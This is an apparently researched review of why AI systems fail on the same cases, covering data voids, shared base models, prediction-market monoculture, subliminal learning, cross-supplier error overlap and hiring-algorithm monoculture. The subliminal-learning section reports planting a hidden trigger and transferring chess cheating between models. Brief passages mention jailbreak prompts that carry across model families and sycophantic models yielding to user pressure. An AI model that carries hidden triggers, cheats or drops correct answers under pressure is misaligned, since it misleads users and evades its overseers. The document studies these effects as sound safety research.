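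Results are much worse when researchers look for data voids on purpose. The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on false or contested claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. According to *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude repeated the claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those answers, compared with 20% for Mistral, so Mistral's users saw unchallenged claims more often even though both models faced the same lack of reliable sources.

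An invented example shows how data voids can produce joint failures. Suppose 10% of questions fall into a void, where each of four chatbots has a 70% chance of repeating a false claim. On all other questions the chance is 2%, and given the type of question the chatbots err independently. Each chatbot is then wrong on 8.8% of questions. All four are wrong together on

$$0.1 \times 0.7^4 + 0.9 \times 0.02^4 \approx 2.4\%$$

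of questions, about 400 times the rate that independence would give. Unlike questions that are hard in themselves, these become easier for every chatbot as soon as somebody publishes a reliable page.

The wording of a question can also produce the same error in several chatbots without any shared document. Alyukov and colleagues note that several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same questions, and argue that the chatbots would be unlikely to invent the same thing. However, the questions described the false claims, so a chatbot could have taken the claim from the question. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of questions that contained a subtle false premise.

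GDI tried to block the sources using a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in Claude's search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to show any effect. Other sites may have repeated the claims, or the questions alone may have suggested them.

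Blocking a site also fails if its claims have reached a source that developers would not want to block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites. A chatbot that excludes the whole network could therefore still pick up one of its claims from Wikipedia, and so could every other chatbot that retrieves the same article. But the claim is easier to correct there than on 150 hostile websites, since any editor can remove it.

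## Do systems built on the same foundation model fail on the same cases?

A company that builds a product on a foundation model usually adapts the model first, for instance by training it further on examples of the work it will do. Adaptation can remove some of the model's errors and add others, so two products built on the same model won't necessarily fail on the same cases. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues proposed the *component-sharing hypothesis*, that systems fail the same people more often when they share components. They tested it for shared training data and shared foundation models, using the homogenization ratio described earlier.

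### Shared training data

The largest test used US census survey records on 3.6 million people. The researchers trained one model to predict whether a person had a job, another to predict how their income compared with the poverty line, and a third to predict whether they had health insurance. They trained the three models either all on the same sample of people or each on a separate sample of the same size. They counted a joint failure when all three models were wrong about the same person.

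Bommasani and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 German credit contracts and on a third dataset, with four types of model. Sharing the sample generally made failures more alike, most clearly on the credit data. On the census data, separate samples sometimes led to at least as much overlap as a shared one. Few people are failed by every model, so chance can change the ratio a good deal.

The models' error rates were almost the same in both conditions, and only the overlap of their errors differed. The gap in overlap closed as the samples grew, because models trained on large samples from one source learn much the same things. Two companies that each collect their own data from the same websites may therefore gain little independence.

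On the census data, the ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1. Auditors who compared only racial groups would have found almost no overlap.

### Shared foundation models

For images, the researchers trained two systems on photographs of celebrities, one to detect whether a person was wearing earrings and the other a necklace. They built this pair in three ways. In *linear probing*, they left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings. In *fine-tuning*, they also trained CLIP itself. In the third, they used CLIP's design but started from random weights, so the systems learned only from the celebrity photographs.

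For text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. They trained no text systems from scratch but added BitFit, a form of fine-tuning that changes only 0.08% of the model's parameters (the numbers learned during training).

| Method | Share of foundation model left unchanged | Overlap of failures, pictures | Overlap of failures, text |
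|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 100% | Middle | Highest |
| BitFit | 99.92% | Not tested | About the same as fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | Lowest | About the same as BitFit |
| Training from scratch | No foundation model | Highest | Not tested |

The hypothesis predicts that overlap falls from the top row to the bottom. But the image systems with no foundation model overlapped the most, which surprised the researchers. They conjecture that these systems picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the other systems from doing so.

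If that is right, the experiment didn't really compare sharing with not sharing, because all the image systems learned from the same celebrity photographs, and the ones trained from scratch had no other training data. A cleaner test would compare two systems built on one foundation model with two systems built on different foundation models of similar quality.

Linear probing led to more overlap in failures than fine-tuning did, for both images and text. This is to be expected, because after linear probing every system still receives the same embedding, with the same distinctions missing. Fine-tuning gives each system its own version of the encoder, which may separate inputs that the original confused.

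BitFit left nearly all of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, but the resulting systems' failures overlapped no more than those of fully fine-tuned systems. The number of parameters two systems share is therefore a poor predictor of how similar their failures will be, since a small change in the right place can alter a model's behavior a lot.

The text results are weaker evidence than the image results because the four text tasks used different texts, so no single case could fail in all four. The researchers could only compare failure rates between groups of texts sorted by gender.

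### Ten copies of one language model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which every system runs the same model. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a certain answer is right, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate. This works well if the traders' errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

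The traders in the main experiment were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each question had one true answer and one false one, and many questions were about common misconceptions. The copies took turns over three rounds. Each received the current price and bet only if its confidence in its answer was higher than that price.

The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. Seeing the same prices could have contributed, but when the researchers ran copies separately, the correlation still averaged 0.68 across four model families. Ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

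The ten-copy market was right on 67.6% of questions, compared with 70.2% for one copy on its own. That difference is within the market's 5.2-point margin of error, and other ten-copy runs scored 68.0% and 70.4%, so the result doesn't show that the market made the forecasts worse. The market didn't help, and using 40 copies didn't help either.

These copies are more alike than two companies' products would normally be, because they had the same instructions and differed only through random choices in generating the answers. The correlation therefore depends heavily on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random those choices are. For Llama, the correlation was 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.54 at 1.0, while accuracy was similar at both.

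When the researchers gave the ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no apparent loss of accuracy. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40. At that level, ten forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Different roles therefore brought the correlation between copies of one model close to that between different model families, although the two figures come from different set-ups. The 0.68 figure probably overstates the correlation between products that companies have adapted separately.

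### Does preference training cause the correlation?

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favor the better one. They compared models just before and after this stage, which used direct preference optimization (DPO). The last column of the table is a rough calculation from their figures, using $f^2 + r f(1-f)$ for an error rate $f$ and a correlation $r$.

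| Model | Error correlation, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Two copies both wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% | 25% → 29% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% | 20% → 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned at Princeton | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% | 25% → 32% |

The correlation rose in all three cases. Each pair of models differs only in the added training stage, so that stage very likely caused the increase. But no model received a similar amount of a different kind of extra training, so something about the stage other than the preferences might be responsible. The Princeton result is the least reliable of the three because that model was barely better than guessing before DPO.

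A higher correlation doesn't always mean more joint failures. After preference training, the larger Tulu model was so much more accurate that two copies were both wrong slightly less often than before.

The experiment also compares a model only with copies of itself. A model that answers more consistently will also repeat its mistakes more consistently. The study did not test whether two companies that apply different preference training to the same base model end up with models that make the same errors.

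### What adapted models inherit from their base

Gaps in knowledge are the simplest kind of inherited failure. If a base model's training data contained nothing about a recent law or a rare language, every product built on that model has the same gap until its developer supplies the missing material through further training or a search tool.

Biases can also persist through finetuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of the two instruction datasets that developers had used to turn these models into assistants. They ran each combination three times and compared the resulting patterns of bias.

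Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. For example, developers' own instruction training had made OLMo less inclined than T5 to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion was believable. When the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most models kept their base's direction on this bias. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

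In the comparison that used one score per bias, models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. For models with the same instruction data, the figure was about 4%. The study shows that the base matters more than the instruction data, but it does not show that the base determines most of an adapted model's behavior.

Adapted models can also inherit security weaknesses from their base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that prompts developed on public base models could get around the safety training of models adapted from them, so one weakness can expose a whole family of products.

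Kim and colleagues likewise found that models from the same company make more correlated errors. This is only indirect evidence about shared foundation models, because models from one company usually also share training data and methods.

### Subliminal learning

An adapted model can also pick up a trait from another model built on the same base, even if the base never had that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. It matters because developers often train models on text written by other models.

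*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with a "teacher" model instructed to love cats. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a "student" on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model but never sees the instructions about cats. Finally, they ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

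In one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student model trained on 25,800 of these number lists named the cat 87% of the time, which nobody would have expected from reading the numbers.

The original study also tested teachers and students with different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model from Alibaba. This control is important because a coded message about owls in the numbers could have worked on any model able to read it.

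Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the student and teacher starting from the same parameters. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training the student to produce those numbers moves its parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference too. If a model starts from different parameters, training it on the same numbers moves them in a direction that has little to do with cats.

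A much smaller experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows the mechanism more clearly. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that were not used for the task. They then trained a second network, which started from the same parameters as the first, only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise. The second network could then classify digits, even though its training included no images of them.

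Later studies mostly support the importance of a shared base, though transfer can occur without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Feng and colleagues used far more data, a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training on them, a Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, compared with 57% to 80% for Qwen students.

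Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia models, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When both came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in the control group. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and the order of training data, 19% of students had a stronger preference than every control, and the typical increase was 0.8 points.

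That advantage disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished lists of numbers. Those include the probabilities of animal names, which give the student more direct information about the preference. In a related experiment, removing the animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer.

Ordinary text can also pass a preference from one model to another with a different base. Feng and colleagues examined answers from a teacher model that favored Catholicism, after other researchers had filtered out all explicit references to the religion. About one answer in 200 still contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". Better filtering can catch such words, but not a signal in numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

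Dubiński and colleagues transferred more worrying traits than favorite animals between models with the same base. In one experiment, they planted a hidden trigger that made a teacher model answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists then answered in French for 23.5% of questions with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, they trained students on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

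Researchers disagree about how easily this would happen in practice. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when training could change all of a model's parameters. They concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Feng and colleagues also found almost no transfer under full training with 25,800 lists, but strong transfer with 500,000. This is good evidence against the artifact explanation, but it also means that full training needs a great deal of data from one teacher before the trait appears.

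### What determines whether a flaw survives adaptation

Some flaws in adapted models come from later training rather than from the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models follow misleading hints in a question, such as the user's own opinion. Most base models rarely did, and the weakness came largely from the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant.

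Later training can make models with the same base fail on different cases. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded which moral judgments and factual claims they abandoned under pressure from a user. An earlier version of a model, saved after its own preference training, best predicted where the finished model would give in. A sibling with the same base but different later training was a much worse predictor, and the base itself was the worst.

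This seems to conflict with the finding of Itzhak and colleagues that biases mostly come from the base model. A likely explanation is that later training includes many examples of how to respond to people's opinions, but few that reward or punish, say, a preference for options described by survival rates rather than mortality rates. A flaw is more likely to persist if the new training examples rarely involve it.

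How much fine-tuning changes the model probably matters too. Feng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that LoRA preserves more of a model's existing behavior than full fine-tuning does, presumably including its flaws. But full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, may not remove those flaws either. Itzhak and colleagues examined fully fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models and found that their biases still followed those of the base model.

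A flaw can also seem to be gone when it is only inactive. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt while training a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favorite animals when tested with that prompt, but in 13% without it, close to the 9% before training. A developer who tested the student only without the prompt would have missed most of the effect.

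The chance of a joint failure also depends on whether developers adapt the base model independently. Suppose a flaw in the base model has a 50% chance of surviving each developer's training. If five developers use unrelated data and methods, the chance that it survives in all five products is about 3%. If they all use the same public instruction dataset and method, so that the flaw survives in either all five products or none, that chance is 50%.

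## Do models from different suppliers fail independently?

A company that worries about flaws in its supplier's model can buy a second model from another supplier and compare their answers. This helps more if the two models make different mistakes. Several large studies have found that models from different companies fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from some cases being hard for any model.

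### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of products on the market. It used an audit of nine commercial systems, three each for images, speech and text, from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The audit covered 11 datasets and 1.7 million data points. In every setting, the three systems all failed or all succeeded more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

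When one system improved, joint results improved less than the baseline predicted. According to Stanford HAI, the gains went to people other systems already classified correctly.

The difficulty of the recordings could explain both findings. Some recordings are hard for any speech system. A company that improves its product will probably fix the easier errors first, and its competitors may already have fixed those.

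Differences in difficulty don't explain the study's results on skin disease as easily. Three models and two dermatologists judged 656 images of skin lesions. The models' results were more alike than the baseline on images of dark skin and slightly less alike on images of light skin, while the dermatologists showed no such disparity. If lesions on dark skin were simply harder to classify, the dermatologists should have shown the same pattern, though two dermatologists are too few to settle the matter.

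### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The most extensive evidence on language models comes from Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 of them. The table gives their results for the two leaderboards described earlier. Its lower rows come from a regression, which estimates each factor's effect with the others held constant.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 71 | 349 |
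| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Rate if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of sharing a developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | No data | +7.6 points |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree at a rate about 27 points above random. Sharing a developer adds only another 2 points. A buyer who switches to a second supplier therefore avoids very little of the agreement, at least by this measure.

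Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,100 of the HELM questions (22%), and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models, but this much agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anyone who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

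The effect of accuracy is the most worrying result because it suggests that models become more alike as they improve, but mistakes in the test could explain part of it. Suppose the official answer is wrong for 3% of four-option questions. Two unrelated models each know the right answer to 60% of all questions and otherwise guess among the wrong options. When the test marks both wrong, their answers match 36% of the time. If each model knows 95% of the answers, they match 89% of the time, because in most of these cases both models gave the right answer and the official answer was wrong. Tempting wrong options could have a similar effect, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct.

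The reanalysis by Jo and coauthors suggests that question difficulty could account for almost all of the excess agreement on HELM, but probably not all of it on Hugging Face.

The overlap also distorts evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong.

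### Twenty models read the same résumés

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that used these ratings to choose whom to interview. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

If 20 firms each chose 25% of applicants to interview at random, $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mix of models, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but it still left out far more people than independent decisions would have. When every firm used a model from the same company, or the latest model from one of several companies, only somewhat more applicants were left out than with a random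 mix.

The 20% is not all error, because some applicants may be a poor fit for the job.

In a second simulation, 30 firms with one job each made offers to a pool of 60 applicants until the jobs were filled, so the number of people hired hardly depended on the models. When all the firms used one model, the people hired got jobs at firms they liked better, because highly rated applicants got many offers and could choose. But the applicants human raters thought best were less likely to find a job than in the other markets that used models. The firms did best with the latest models, whose higher accuracy outweighed the greater similarity of their ratings.

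The simulation also varied how many applications people sent. With random decisions, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. With a single shared model, the ratio was about two, because additional applications mostly received the same judgment. Sharing a model therefore reduced the advantage of people with the time to apply widely.

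### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Unlike exam questions, questions about future events have no answer key that a test writer could get wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose outcomes were already known but not revealed in the prompt. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula given earlier, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

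Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation stayed about the same, at 0.78.

The 0.77 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and pick their probabilities at random between 0 and 1. If half the questions resolve as yes, the correlation between their errors is

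$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{forecast}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{outcome})} = \frac{1/4}{1/12 + 1/4} = 0.75$$

The two sets of forecasts are independent, yet their errors correlate almost as strongly as those of the three language models. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no outcomes. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. The résumé ratings have a milder form of the same problem, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from every model's score before correlating the differences.

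The evidence is better that the models tend to err in the same direction. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts shortly before the launch with its forecasts a few months later. The community's forecasts had moved slightly toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but they had also moved toward the eventual outcomes, as expected when forecasters learn more. After he controlled for this, the shift toward the models' forecasts was small and not statistically significant.

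This null result is weak evidence that there is no effect. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The model forecasts also came from 2025, so nobody could have consulted them in early 2023. And Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled; their collective forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

In another test, Spiro compared how human and model biases varied across five subjects, such as technology and health. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterward the correlation was −0.28, but with only five subjects the change could easily be chance. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. If so, a person who asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer that shares their own bias.

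### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models may give similar answers even when a request has no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models in its main analysis, using 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measuring similarity with an embedding model. Responses from two different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

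Responses to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for judging 0.71, because even two people who both describe an iPhone case will use many of the same words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of the range between models is about what one would expect from different ideas on the same subject.

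Schaeffer and colleagues found that an effect remains against this stricter baseline. Between 20% and 32% of their different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*. However, the 61% comes from repeated responses by the same model, so it reflects how repetitive each model is more than how similar different suppliers' models are.

They also reexamined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to give two groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. In new responses from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver, and many other images appeared occasionally. The claim of two groups was wrong, but the three rival companies' models still mostly chose the same metaphor. Answers about time were among the least varied across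 the 12 topics they tried.

People might choose the river just as often, since it is an ancient metaphor. To check, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but they did not use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models.

Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett (2025) found models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's were. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found substantially more variation in their preferences than in the responses of 21 leading models.

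One-word answers avoid the problem of measuring similarity with embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ranks 105 models by how unusual their answers are. Microsoft's phi-4 came first and avoided the most common answer 73% of the time. The much more capable Claude Fable 5 came 37th, avoiding the most common answer 41% of the time and giving practically no answers unique to it.

### Equally accurate models can still disagree about people

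Research on *multiplicity* addresses the opposite concern, that equally good models treat the same person differently for no good reason. Suppose two lenders' models each judge 80% of applicants correctly. The models never disagree if they make the same mistakes, but they disagree on 40% of applicants if their mistakes don't overlap. Whether those applicants get a loan then depends on which lender they ask.

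Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, give a general definition. Two models $h_1$ and $h_2$ count as equally good if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on every performance measure that matters:

$$\delta_i(h_1, h_2) \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every measure } i$$

Models that count as equally good show multiplicity if they differ by more than some threshold in another respect, such as which people they reject. All the models that count as equally good form a *Rashomon set*, named after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

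In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested whether language models make the same predictions (monoculture) or different ones (multiplicity). They ran 50 open and commercial models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The results fell between the two extremes. The models were similar, but people rarely got a bad result from every model with no recourse. Rewording the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied.

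This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 20% exclusion rate in the résumé simulation, where each firm turned away three quarters of its applicants. Total exclusion also becomes rarer as the number of models grows, even if the models are strongly correlated. Suppose 20% of applicants face a 90% chance of rejection by each model and the rest face a 30% chance. About 12% of applicants would be rejected by all of five models, nine times what the simple baseline predicts, but only 0.1% would be rejected by all of 50. Someone looking for an apartment may meet five screening models but is unlikely to meet 50, so a low exclusion rate across a large collection of models is only modest reassurance.

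### Why separately built models might make the same mistakes

Overlapping training data is the most obvious explanation for shared errors. Developers collect much of their text from the same public web, so a misconception that is common there can reach all of their models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four model families on their knowledge of writing systems. The families tended to attribute nonexistent features to scripts in the same places, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. They also tended to miss real features in the same places, with slightly higher correlations. The study attributes this to shared web text because the four families, it argues, differ in essentially everything else. That conclusion is too strong, because rival developers also use similar designs and training methods, and some features may be hard to identify from any source.

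Models also learn from each other's outputs. A developer may train a model on a rival model's answers, or on scraped web pages that a rival model wrote. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that hidden preferences pass only weakly between models with different bases, but a plainly stated false claim can pass to any model trained on it. Jiang and colleagues list contamination from other models' outputs and shared data pipelines as possible reasons for the similarity they found, but say the causes remain unclear because companies keep their training details secret.

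Preference training may narrow different models' outputs in the same way. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that models can produce only positive reviews of books that readers had mixed opinions about. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of the results, the narrowing was worse in models trained on human feedback. If every developer rewards a similar cheerful style, models that started out different could end up alike. The prediction-market study described earlier tested only copies of the same model, so it did not test this possibility.

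The way developers collect preferences could add to the problem. People can choose only among the answers they see, and *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that existing methods offer answers too similar to reveal how much people's preferences differ. For example, if both answers to a political question take the same cautious position, the model can't learn from either choice that some people wanted a different position.

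Developers' habits may also matter. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish choices that developers make to achieve a known effect from *conventional* choices, such as copying a popular design or setting without checking whether it suits the task. Conventional choices make models more alike even when many equally accurate alternatives exist. This could reconcile the two literatures, because the set of good models may be large and varied while developers with the same habits keep picking from a small part of it.

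The most far-reaching explanation is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become larger and more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, because all of them are modeling the same world. In 2025 Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from one model's space into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. This is possible only if the two models arrange texts in a similar pattern, just as two unlabeled maps of a country can be matched by the shape of its coast. Kim and colleagues suggest that such similarities may help explain shared errors.

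But similar representations can contain different mistakes. If models converge because they all capture reality better, they should agree more on right answers, but that alone doesn't imply they will agree more on wrong ones. Two embedding spaces can also match in overall layout and still differ on a few unusual items, which may be where the failures occur. For example, the image encoder DINOv2 separates many pictures that another encoder, CLIP, confuses.

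Models can also share an error that none of them learned in training. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines systems in which several companies' models extract facts from financial filings using the same selected passages, prompt and rules. If the passages leave out the relevant loan agreement, all the models can miss it and still agree perfectly. One shared rule determines whether to count only the main body of a company's annual report or its attachments too. The paper found that this rule changed the measured trend in how many companies disclose the conditions of their debts, and that agreement between models can stay flat when a shared rule changes the results.

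## Does sharing one algorithm harm people or decisions even when nothing breaks?

A shared algorithm can lead its users to worse decisions overall even if it has no bugs and is more accurate than anything they could build themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in 2021 for a simple model of hiring. The result requires only the ordinary inaccuracy of any method of judging applicants, not a faulty update or a sudden change in the economy.

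In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, but the firms see only rankings that may be partly wrong. Each firm can use its own ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

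### Three candidates and two firms

An invented example shows how the more accurate ranking can lose. Candidates A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, so the best the two firms can do is to hire A and B, for a total of 5. A shared screen ranks the candidates correctly 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time it drops A to the bottom, which gives the order B, C, A, and the firms hire B and C for a total of 2. The expected total is

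$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 4.70$$

Now suppose that each firm uses its own screen, which drops A to the bottom 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's. If the first firm makes this mistake and hires B, the second firm will usually hire A. If the first firm hires A, the second hires B even if its own screen has failed, because both orders put B above C. The firms miss A only if both screens fail, which happens 4% of the time, so the expected total is

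$$0.96 \times 5 + 0.04 \times 2 = 4.88$$

Each private screen fails twice as often as the shared one, but together they do better because the second firm can hire the candidate the first overlooked.

The result depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that a failing screen reverses the whole ranking to C, B, A, and that every screen, shared or private, fails 10% of the time. With a shared screen the firms hire C and B when it fails, so the expected total is still 4.70. With private screens, the total is 5 if both work, 3 if one fails (the firms hire A and C) and 2 if both fail:

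$$0.81 \times 5 + 0.18 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 2 = 4.61$$

Sharing now gives the better result. With private screens, C gets a job 19% of the time instead of 10%, because a second independent screen adds a chance of hiring a bad candidate as well as a chance of finding a good one.

### Why firms might adopt it anyway

Sharing a screen lowers the combined value of the two firms' hires from 4.88 to 4.70, and the firms have no reason to accept that loss. If the first firm has used the shared screen, the second can expect a hire worth 2.04 with its own screen but only 1.80 with the shared one. Even before the firms know who will hire first, a firm whose rival uses the shared screen can expect 2.42 with its own screen and 2.35 with the shared one, so at least one of them would stop using the shared screen.

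Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem also shows that, under two conditions, two firms can each gain by using the same algorithm, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither used it. Such an algorithm exists for any accuracy of the firms' private rankings, and it is more accurate than those rankings.

- *Preference for the first position.* Take two independent, equally accurate rankings that disagree about who is best. On average, the candidate in first place on one of them must be worth more than the candidate in second place on that same ranking.
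- *Preference for weaker competition.* A firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the values of the first two candidates on one ranking, and $\sigma_1$ is the value of the first candidate on the other, the preference for the first position is

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$$

This is equivalent to the firm hiring second preferring a fresh ranking to the next name on the list its rival used. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare it to a committee that has hired its top choice and has a second post to fill. The committee can take the next name on its list, or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates again.

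The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' private rankings. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own ranking, because a fresh ranking is better than sharing its rival's. If the algorithm were perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. But it would do better using its own ranking if its rival also used a private ranking, which is less accurate than the algorithm. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm together. If the algorithm is made very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both would still gain by giving it up together.

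This happens in the three-candidate example if the shared screen drops A 5% of the time and the private screens still drop it 20% of the time. The table shows the expected value of one firm's hire.

| | Rival uses the shared screen | Rival uses its own screen |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the shared screen | 2.425 | 2.56 |
| Firm uses its own screen | 2.41 | 2.44 |

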